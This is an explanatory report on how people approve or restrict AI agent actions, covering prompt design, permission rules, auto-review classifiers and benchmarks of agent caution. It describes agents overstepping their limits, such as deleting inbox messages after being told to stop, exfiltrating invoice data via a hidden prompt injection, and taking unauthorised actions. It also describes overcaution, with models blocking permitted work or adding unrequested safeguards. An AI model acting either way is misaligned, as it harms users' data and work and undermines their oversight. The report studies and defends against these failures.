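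- *Interrupting may replace refusing.* Somebody who has turned off the prompts can stop an unwanted action only by interrupting. The rise from 5% to 9% could therefore hide a fall in the total number of actions that users stop.
- *Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors.* Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone.

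The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that the change was small. It reported that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. As with approvals, this lack of intervention could be appropriate if little went wrong.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many harmful actions each group let through. A useful experiment would plant the same errors in sessions with and without automatic approval and count how many the users stopped in time. Even an attentive user can't interrupt a permanent deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

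### What a request should show

Even a careful reader can find a request impossible to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but nothing in the request shows the earlier step that put raw data in the file.

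Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each to find out what helps people catch errors. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Wrong actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
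| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last interface would show the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoice data and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It would put these facts next to the user's original instructions and link them to the steps that prove them. The reviewer would still have to decide whether sending the attachment breaks the instructions.

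Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last interface reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 wrong actions with either interface.

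Because half of the requests were wrong, the volunteers expected trouble in a way that real users don't. The summaries they were given were also correct. If the program that writes a summary makes a mistake, people may accept the summary without opening the evidence, which is another example of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues therefore want summaries to link every statement to its evidence and to show where evidence is missing.

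Better requests also take longer to read. Compared with the short description, the last interface added about 17 seconds per request and prevented about 31 wrong approvals for every 100 wrong requests. If one request in 100 is wrong and these rates hold, the extra reading saves time overall only when a wrong approval wastes more than about an hour and a half. Reviewers also refused legitimate actions more often, and if each of those refusals wastes 5 minutes, the threshold rises to about three hours. Designers should therefore keep detailed requests for serious actions and find a way to avoid asking about the rest.

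### Offering a better answer than "always allow"

A system can ask less often by letting one answer cover later actions. Many agents offer "allow once" or "always allow", but "always allow" can cover everything a tool does. A user who chooses it for a file search in a sales folder may also have permitted searches of their entire home directory.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in one folder or emails only to one recipient. It asks again when the agent goes beyond what the user has allowed. The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions, and ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 such actions. With permanent permission for a whole tool, none were flagged.

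In a trial, 16 users each tried both kinds of prompt. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when it was limited in scope, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. Under ConLeash, about 42% of the agent's actions needed no new question because an earlier answer covered them. Fifteen of the 16 users preferred ConLeash.

The trial had only 16 participants, recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and the researchers were testing their own program. It also measured which permissions people chose, not how often they missed errors. Asking again when an agent leaves the sales folder gives the user another chance to notice, but the user can still click "yes" without reading. Before the trial, only 3 of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them.

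For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

About 77% of users look more closely at requests to change or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Users also care whether they can undo an action, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether this is possible and how to do it. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may have been tired or in a hurry. An agent that stops asking because of those approvals may be acting on a preference the user doesn't have.

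A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. A single "deny" button doesn't show whether the person means "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. People tend to overestimate how careful they are, so the survey is better evidence of what users want to know than of how many errors they catch.

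### Writing a request

These findings suggest a procedure for designing requests. No single study has tested all of it together.

1. *Show what will happen and how it differs from what the user asked for.* Quote the user's instruction, name the exact action, and state its result in plain words. Put anything beyond the instruction first, since people are most likely to miss extras. Say whether the user can undo the action, and until when. Take these facts from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own description may repeat its mistake.
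2. *Bundle only actions that deserve the same answer.* Forty thumbnails from the same program can share one request. A contract should have its own, even if the agent wants to delete it for the same reason.
3. *Ask at the point where an answer can still change the result, and no more often than necessary.* Replace questions about minor actions with an undo or a permission of limited scope. There is no established safe number of requests per day, so watch whether the miss rate rises as people answer more of them.
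4. *Ask somebody who can judge the action and has the right to approve it.* They also need time to look. A second reviewer helps most if they see the evidence before they see the first reviewer's answer, as otherwise they may simply agree with it.
5. *Offer answers that match what people might mean.* Besides yes and no, these could include a safer version of the action, permission for one folder, or a refusal that rules out the whole approach.

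For the Downloads folder, the request might read: "You asked me to clean up generated files. My list includes signed_lease.pdf and budget.xlsx, which may not be generated, so I'll keep both unless you select them. May I permanently delete the other 38, which are thumbnails from your photo program? You can't undo this." The user could delete the thumbnails, move them to the Trash, or keep everything.

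### Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

A designer can test whether people catch errors by planting some among real requests, as Anthropic did. A planted request should look like any other, and approving it should have no effect. Some planted errors should be obvious, like deleting a whole drive, and others should resemble mistakes the agent actually makes, such as adding one wrong file to a correct list. An organisation can tell its staff that it runs such tests without telling them when.

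The miss rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers approve, out of those they see. If reviewers approve 10 out of 50, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34%. Even if they catch all of the first 30, the true miss rate could be almost 10%. If one request in 50 contained a planted error, ten reviewers who each answer 40 requests a day would see 50 planted errors in just over six working days.

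The designer should also count the harmless requests people refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero. For each request, the designer should record how many the person had already answered that day and how long the answer took. If misses rise steadily through the day, the designer should cut the number of requests. If people miss the same kind of error from the first request onwards, the designer should change the wording or the evidence.

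The measured miss rate will probably be somewhat too low, because planting errors makes them more common and people who know that tests are running may read more carefully. The extra care is welcome while the tests continue. If the miss rate stays high after a redesign, approval shouldn't be the only safeguard, and an irreversible action needs a delay, a backup or a limit on what the agent can reach.

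## Setting permission rules for AI agents

Delays, backups and limits only help if somebody has decided in advance which actions they cover. For an AI agent, that decision usually takes the form of *permission rules*, which match each kind of action to a response: allow it, ask about it or forbid it. A set of rules is a *policy*. The assistant that tidies the Downloads folder could work under this one:

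| Action | Response |
|---|---|
| List the files in the Downloads folder | Allow |
| Move files from the folder to the Trash | Allow up to 100 a day, then ask |
| Delete files permanently or empty the Trash | Ask |
| Open or change anything outside the folder | Forbid |
| Change these rules | Forbid |
| Anything else | Ask |

A program compares each action with the policy before the action runs. It also needs a way to handle actions that match several rules or none. In a program that Yan built to test such policies, the strictest matching rule applies, and an action that matches no rule goes to the user.

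A system must also translate rules written in everyday words into technical operations. Yan used a language model to read the description of each tool an agent could call and sort the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A rule that names a folder avoids this problem because a simple program can check where a file is.

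### Four ways to give permission

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons available by April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while working, 14 let people write rules, and 16 let them limit which files, networks or tools the agent could reach. The designs give permission in four main ways.

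| Arrangement | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether this action may run | Attention declines as requests pile up |
| Approval of a plan | Whether to go ahead with a list of steps | The plan may leave out the detail that matters |
| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, ask about or forbid | Rules are often too broad, and people rarely narrow them |
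| Review by a second model | What the task is, and sometimes what the reviewer should block | The reviewer may misjudge what the user authorised |

A user can approve a plan with one decision instead of approving dozens of actions separately. But a user who reads the plan "delete the thumbnails, then compress the old videos" can't tell from it that one of the "thumbnails" is a scanned contract. The coding agent Devin therefore has a second checkpoint, where the user reviews the finished code changes.

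Standing rules tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission. According to Wang, Li and Tian, only two of the 21 products have any way to narrow permissions again. Rules that people write themselves can also be very broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

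In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended towards extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permissions covered, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a web browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

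### Why the rule is enforced outside the agent

The easiest way to set a rule is to write it into the agent's instructions, and many coding agents read a file of such rules at the start of each session. The agent then has to enforce the rules on itself, using judgement that a mistake or a malicious web page may already have distorted. Wang, Li and Tian compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

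Developers also optimise an agent to finish its task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to use a separate model whose only job is to decide whether an action should run.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file with a gate, a simple filter that blocked forbidden requests to a test service. Agents rarely attempted such requests. With the gate in place, they did so in 5 of 90 steps (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times.

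This shows that the gate worked, but it doesn't show that the rules file was useless. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the agents with the rules file always ran behind the gate in these tests, so nobody knows how often they would have broken the rules without the gate.

The file did have one effect that Dhuri hadn't planned. Two of its rules conflicted, and the agents interpreted them differently, as can happen with any written rules. One rule required a safeguard against duplicate requests, and the other told agents to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the safeguard, and its pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99% to 68%.

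The survey by Wang, Li and Tian ranks methods of enforcement from least to most reliable: the agent policing itself, a second model, a program that applies fixed rules, and the operating system or an isolated machine. People without technical skills usually end up with the least reliable method, because they write rules in ordinary language and the more reliable methods require code or administrator access.

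The agent must also be unable to loosen the rules. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a settings file inside a project can't turn on either of the two modes that remove most permission questions. Without that restriction, a project downloaded from a stranger could turn off the user's protection.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's default used to be to ask before every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Auto mode replaces most of these questions. Anthropic previewed it in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. It sorts actions into three tiers:

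1. *Safe tools pass.* These can read and search but can't change anything. Actions covered by the user's own narrow rules also pass, but auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows all Python programs.
2. *Edits inside the project pass.* The user can review and reverse them with a tool such as Git.
3. *A classifier judges everything else.* This is a separate language model that reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

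The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no check that favours blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it for longer before deciding.

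Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the needless blocks but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

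Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 5 of them overreach. At these rates, auto mode would block about 4 of the 5, along with about 4 harmless actions, so about half of its blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode starts asking the person. If nobody is available to ask, the agent stops.

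In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "Clean up the generated files" doesn't make clear whether the user permits permanent deletion.

Newer figures for auto mode vary widely with the kind of action. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers, most of whom had approved them.

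The second tier was part of the reason, because about 37% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier did not review. On cleanup tasks, agents that couldn't find the usual command often edited the underlying files instead, and auto mode missed 93% of the overreaching actions. But the classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic has since given it more information about the project, so its current miss rate on such tasks may be lower.

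A reviewer can also fail because a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy, shows a reviewing model what changed, and discards the changes if the reviewer objects. Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 test tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six other systems, including auto mode with a substitute classifier model.

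Wu and colleagues also tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it turns off outside network access during the trial run.

### The reviewers in Cursor and Codex

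Cursor and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both have a reviewer called Auto-review. Cursor's reviewer handles only actions that aren't already covered by its list of approved commands or its *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Cursor's reviewer can open project files before it decides, so it can read a script that the agent wants to run.

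In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from internal use and on invented dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate. They also ran cases repeatedly to find any that the reviewer sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. These inconsistent decisions usually meant the policy was unclear.

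In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and the approval policy stay the same when a model takes over reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

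| Reviewer | Actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Cursor | About 4% of the actions reviewed | Not published |
| Codex | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of invented cases |

The percentages in the table don't show which reviewer is best. Cursor's 4% includes blocks that were correct, whereas Claude Code's 0.4% counts only mistakes. The tests of overreach also used different actions, and Ji and colleagues' results show how much that can matter. A reviewer that approved everything would interrupt even less often than Cursor's, so Cursor's low rate of interruption shows only that its reviewer is convenient.

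### When users write the rules

People could avoid both constant questions and an opaque reviewer by setting the rules themselves. Yan's experiment with a simulated day tested this with 113 people in three groups. One group approved each action. Another decided only the actions a model passed on to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

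| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

All three groups let nearly all of the required work go ahead, including 94% among people who approved each action and 97% among people with automated review. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval from 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by fewer requests was also too small to distinguish from chance.

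The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide on most overreaching actions case by case. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for reading private information, although every such attempt was overreach and the rule would have stopped them all without blocking any required work.

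The automated reviewer had flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them. An organisation that measures only how many bad actions its reviewer flags would have given this arrangement a perfect score and missed those approvals.

The experiment doesn't prove that writing rules makes people careless, because it used broad categories and a made-up day, and Yan compared whole designs. Someone might sensibly choose "ask" for all spending because a single rule can't separate a $35 ride to the airport from a $25 lounge pass. Yan suggests that the system could use repeated approvals to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person, and let the user confirm them.

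### Raising the required confidence with severity

A *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, put an action inside the envelope only if it is what the user meant, it rests on acceptable information, it uses a permitted method, and the agent has the authority to take it. The agent acts inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent refers the matter to somebody else or does nothing.

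In one example, an AI travel agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks about an increase close to the limit, and it may not buy an international ticket without approval.

An agent often can't be certain that the four conditions hold. In a second version of the envelope, an action *a* is therefore inside it when

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(*a*))

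where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose α, but the action thresholds calculated earlier could supply it. For the Downloads folder, these were 0.95 for moving files to the Trash and 0.999 for deleting them permanently.

If the assistant is 99% sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. At that probability, the assistant may move the files to the Trash but must ask before deleting them permanently. To delete them without asking, it would need to be about 99.975% sure of each condition.

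A designer can make authority a fixed requirement, as with Horvitz's rule, and use probabilities only for the other three conditions. The second version also needs a lower threshold to separate cases where the agent should ask from cases where it should do nothing, but Armesto and Kolb don't supply one.

Armesto and Kolb point out that a series of permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. A policy might let the assistant move files to the Trash and, under a separate rule, empty the Trash when the disk is full. Together, these rules let the assistant permanently delete files without asking. The policy therefore has to limit the combination, for example by never letting the assistant permanently delete files that it put in the Trash itself. Their envelope is a proposal, and they report no test of it with real agents.

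### Developers' norms and European law

Developers also write norms for how their models should behave. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid needless stops during long tasks, for instance by making its choices easy to reverse. Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, since that is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to stay within a scope agreed with the user, including when to pause for approval, and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. These documents guide training and can make an agent less likely to attempt a harmful step, but they don't block a step that the agent attempts.

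Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants and some that control medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date when its rules for most high-risk uses would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check which date is in force.

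### Should a person approve every action?

People need a part in an agent's decisions, but the arguments for this don't show that they should approve every action. The best argument for mandatory approval is that only the user knows what the user wants. Wang, Li and Tian argue that requests are often imprecise, and that even a perfect model can't supply facts the user never mentioned. They add that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the reviewing model in the same way. But they also say that constant approval turns users into "OK-button machines".

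They also argue from industry practice, noting that none of the 21 products they surveyed used a model to check actions against the user's intent. That argument no longer holds, because Claude Code and Cursor have since made such checks the default for new users. Auto mode was already available as a preview when they finished the survey.

Opponents of mandatory approval argue that it protects people less than it seems to. Frequent approval requests also lead some users to turn off the checks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

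Anthropic's experiment also shows that a tired or hurried person may add little to auto mode's checks. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, but it would have brought back all the permission prompts.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

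Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell agents and benefit when those agents work without interruption. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted in August 2026 that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

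Yan's results are more favourable to human approval, but the participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. No published study has compared people with automated reviewers on ambiguous actions like those in Ji and colleagues' test when the people's own files were at risk.

Mandatory approval is easiest to defend for actions that are rare, serious and easy to understand. A hospital can reasonably require it for every increase in a painkiller dose, because a doctor can compare the proposed dose with the patient's readings. A programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day can't give each one the same attention. A sandbox, a reviewer and a short list of actions that always need approval would protect the programmer better.

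## Testing whether a system asks at the right moments

A programmer who has set up a sandbox, a reviewer and a list of actions that need approval still has to test whether the agent stops when it should and continues when it can. The agent can fail at either, so a test has to measure two rates. The under-intervention rate is the share of cases where the agent should stop in which it acts anyway, and the over-intervention rate is the share of cases where it should act in which it stops. Stopping includes asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing.

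Many tests report a single agreement score, the share of all cases the system handled correctly. Suppose two assistants each face 300 permanent deletions, where they should ask, and 200 moves to the Trash, where they should act.

| | Deleted without asking | Asked needlessly | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 6 of 300 (2%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 88.8% |
| Second assistant | 50 of 300 (17%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 88.8% |

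If deleting something without permission loses the user 50 minutes on average and a needless question takes half a minute, the second assistant's errors waste almost eight times as much time. The agreement score also depends on the mix of cases. If asking is right in only 5% of cases, an assistant that never asks scores 95%.

### DelegationBench and its matched pairs

DelegationBench, which Pochampally published in October 2026, reports both error rates. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently, and at least two agreed on the response in 149 of them.

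The models' agreement with the students' majority ranged from 50.6% to 73.4%. These four models show how little that figure reveals about their mistakes:

| Model | Agreement | Under-intervention | Over-intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |

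Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly the same agreement score, but GPT-5.6 Sol acted in more than half of the cases where the students would have stopped.

A system can also score well without identifying what matters in a scenario. Pochampally demonstrated this with a simple keyword rule. The rule asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. It agreed with the students in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

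The benchmark's 48 matched pairs show the rule's weakness. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 pm. The user asked for the move in one scenario, but only for a review of the next day's calendar in the other. The keyword rule changed its decision in 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models shifted in the expected direction in 22 to 34.

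More shifts aren't always better, though, because the students' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 pairs. They would rarely have let the agent act even in the low-stakes version of a stakes pair, so a model that asked in both versions would usually have matched their votes.

The table shows how much each change reduced the share of trials in which the models chose to act. Each feature has 12 pairs.

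| Change | Fall in the models' rate of acting |
|---|---|
| The user did not request the action | 78.3 to 100 points |
| Nobody can undo the action | 16.7 to 63.3 points |
| More is at stake | 0 to 65.0 points |
| Other people will see the result | Between a fall of 16.7 points and a rise of 1.7 |

Pochampally warns that 13 of the 24 pairs testing stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without these pairs, the effect of higher stakes falls from 41.7 points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises from 65.0 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for stakes and reversibility therefore don't reliably predict how a model would respond in other situations.

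The format of the question can also affect how often a model acts. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order or with no options listed. Between formats, the rate of acting changed by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A tester who used only one format could have reached very different conclusions about GPT-OSS-20B depending on which one they chose.

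### Judging an action and taking it

In a follow-up, Pochampally gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools. The models had to choose their own actions instead of judging a proposed one, and they could still send the user a question. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's asking rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 19.2% to 15.8%.

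Models that asked less did not always act more. In the 29 scenarios that Pochampally analysed in more detail, five of the ten models used the expected tool less often than they had chosen to act when judging. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, used the tool in 60.7% of tasks but chose to act in 64.1% of judgements. Flash-Lite is more worrying, because it chose to act in 45.5% of judgements but used the tool in 81.4% of tasks. It probably wasn't choosing safer actions that needed no permission, because two reviewers who checked a sample of tool calls from all the models estimated that about 95% did what the original proposal described.

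The experiment can't show what caused the drop in questions. The tasks hid the proposed action, used a different answer format and never mentioned permission, whereas the judging prompt listed asking for permission as an option. But *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which agents that recognised a command as dangerous when asked directly still took risky actions while working.

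When a task ended in a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." This reply led to action after 117 of the 120 questions that only requested permission, but after just a third of the questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't specify when to act. A test that sends the same reply to every question will therefore make some sensible questions look like failures.

Pochampally also gave three models explicit rules about when to ask. Their average accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 100%, with cases for acting and cases for asking weighted equally. They made the right choice at all 17 decision points adapted from a test of retail customer service. These results support writing permission rules down, but the test cases stated every fact the rules required, while files in a real Downloads folder aren't labeled as generated or irreplaceable.

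DelegationBench uses invented scenarios, so it can't show how often agents in real use face such choices or get them wrong. It also provides little evidence about asking questions of fact, because most of the students chose that response in only 8 scenarios.

### Why some tests find too much caution and others too little

Four other benchmarks from 2026 appear to contradict one another. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which emails to delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The paper's benchmark, AuthorizationBench, turns 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks. Agents took an unauthorised action in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on which of 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) was used.

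Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the tasks come from known failures and the test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden actions possible.

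*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, gives it a reason to stop. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it conflicted. A pair counts as correct only if the agent handles both versions properly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The two best models scored 59.5% and 59.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at acting and Claude Opus 4.7 was better at stopping.

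The other two benchmarks mainly find too much caution. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) had models judge 106 workplace decisions, some based on public scandals. All 30 model configurations correctly blocked a batch of 12,400 debt notices that relied on an unlawful calculation, but 24 also blocked a single notice that had passed every legal check. Models may block authorised cases because they resemble unlawful ones, although the authorised cases may simply be harder to judge.

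In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each job by varying whether it looked risky and whether it was permitted. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden jobs that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted jobs that looked risky. Kimi K3 blocked the same share of forbidden jobs and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones, so a system can be as safe as GPT-5.5 without being as cautious.

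| Study | What the models did | Too little caution | Too much caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Judged described actions | 20.2% to 58.8% | 19.4% to 29.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Used tools | 19.2% | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Used tools | 40.9% | 19.4% |
| Serdar and Mertayak | Judged described actions | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 only | Used tools | 0.5% | 71.3% |

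The percentages measure different things. AuthorizationBench counts only overreach, so an agent that did nothing would score perfectly. The 40.9% in AgentAbstain includes agents that took no harmful action but never told the user they were stopping, which happened in 17.8% of the runs where they should have stopped. The figures for too much caution in the two tests by Liu and Yang and their colleagues also include some tasks that agents attempted but couldn't do.

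Most of the contradiction probably comes from the choice of cases. SteerBench-Work and AgentBoundary include permitted work that looks dangerous, which an overcautious model gets wrong. AgentBoundary's forbidden jobs are harmful requests rewritten to look ordinary. AuthorizationBench instead tests whether an agent avoids unauthorised extra steps in a legitimate job. AgentAbstain tests whether an agent recognises that something is wrong and changes its plan in response. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

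The difference between judging and acting may explain some of the caution in SteerBench-Work, where models only read descriptions, but it can't explain the caution in AgentBoundary, where the models used tools.

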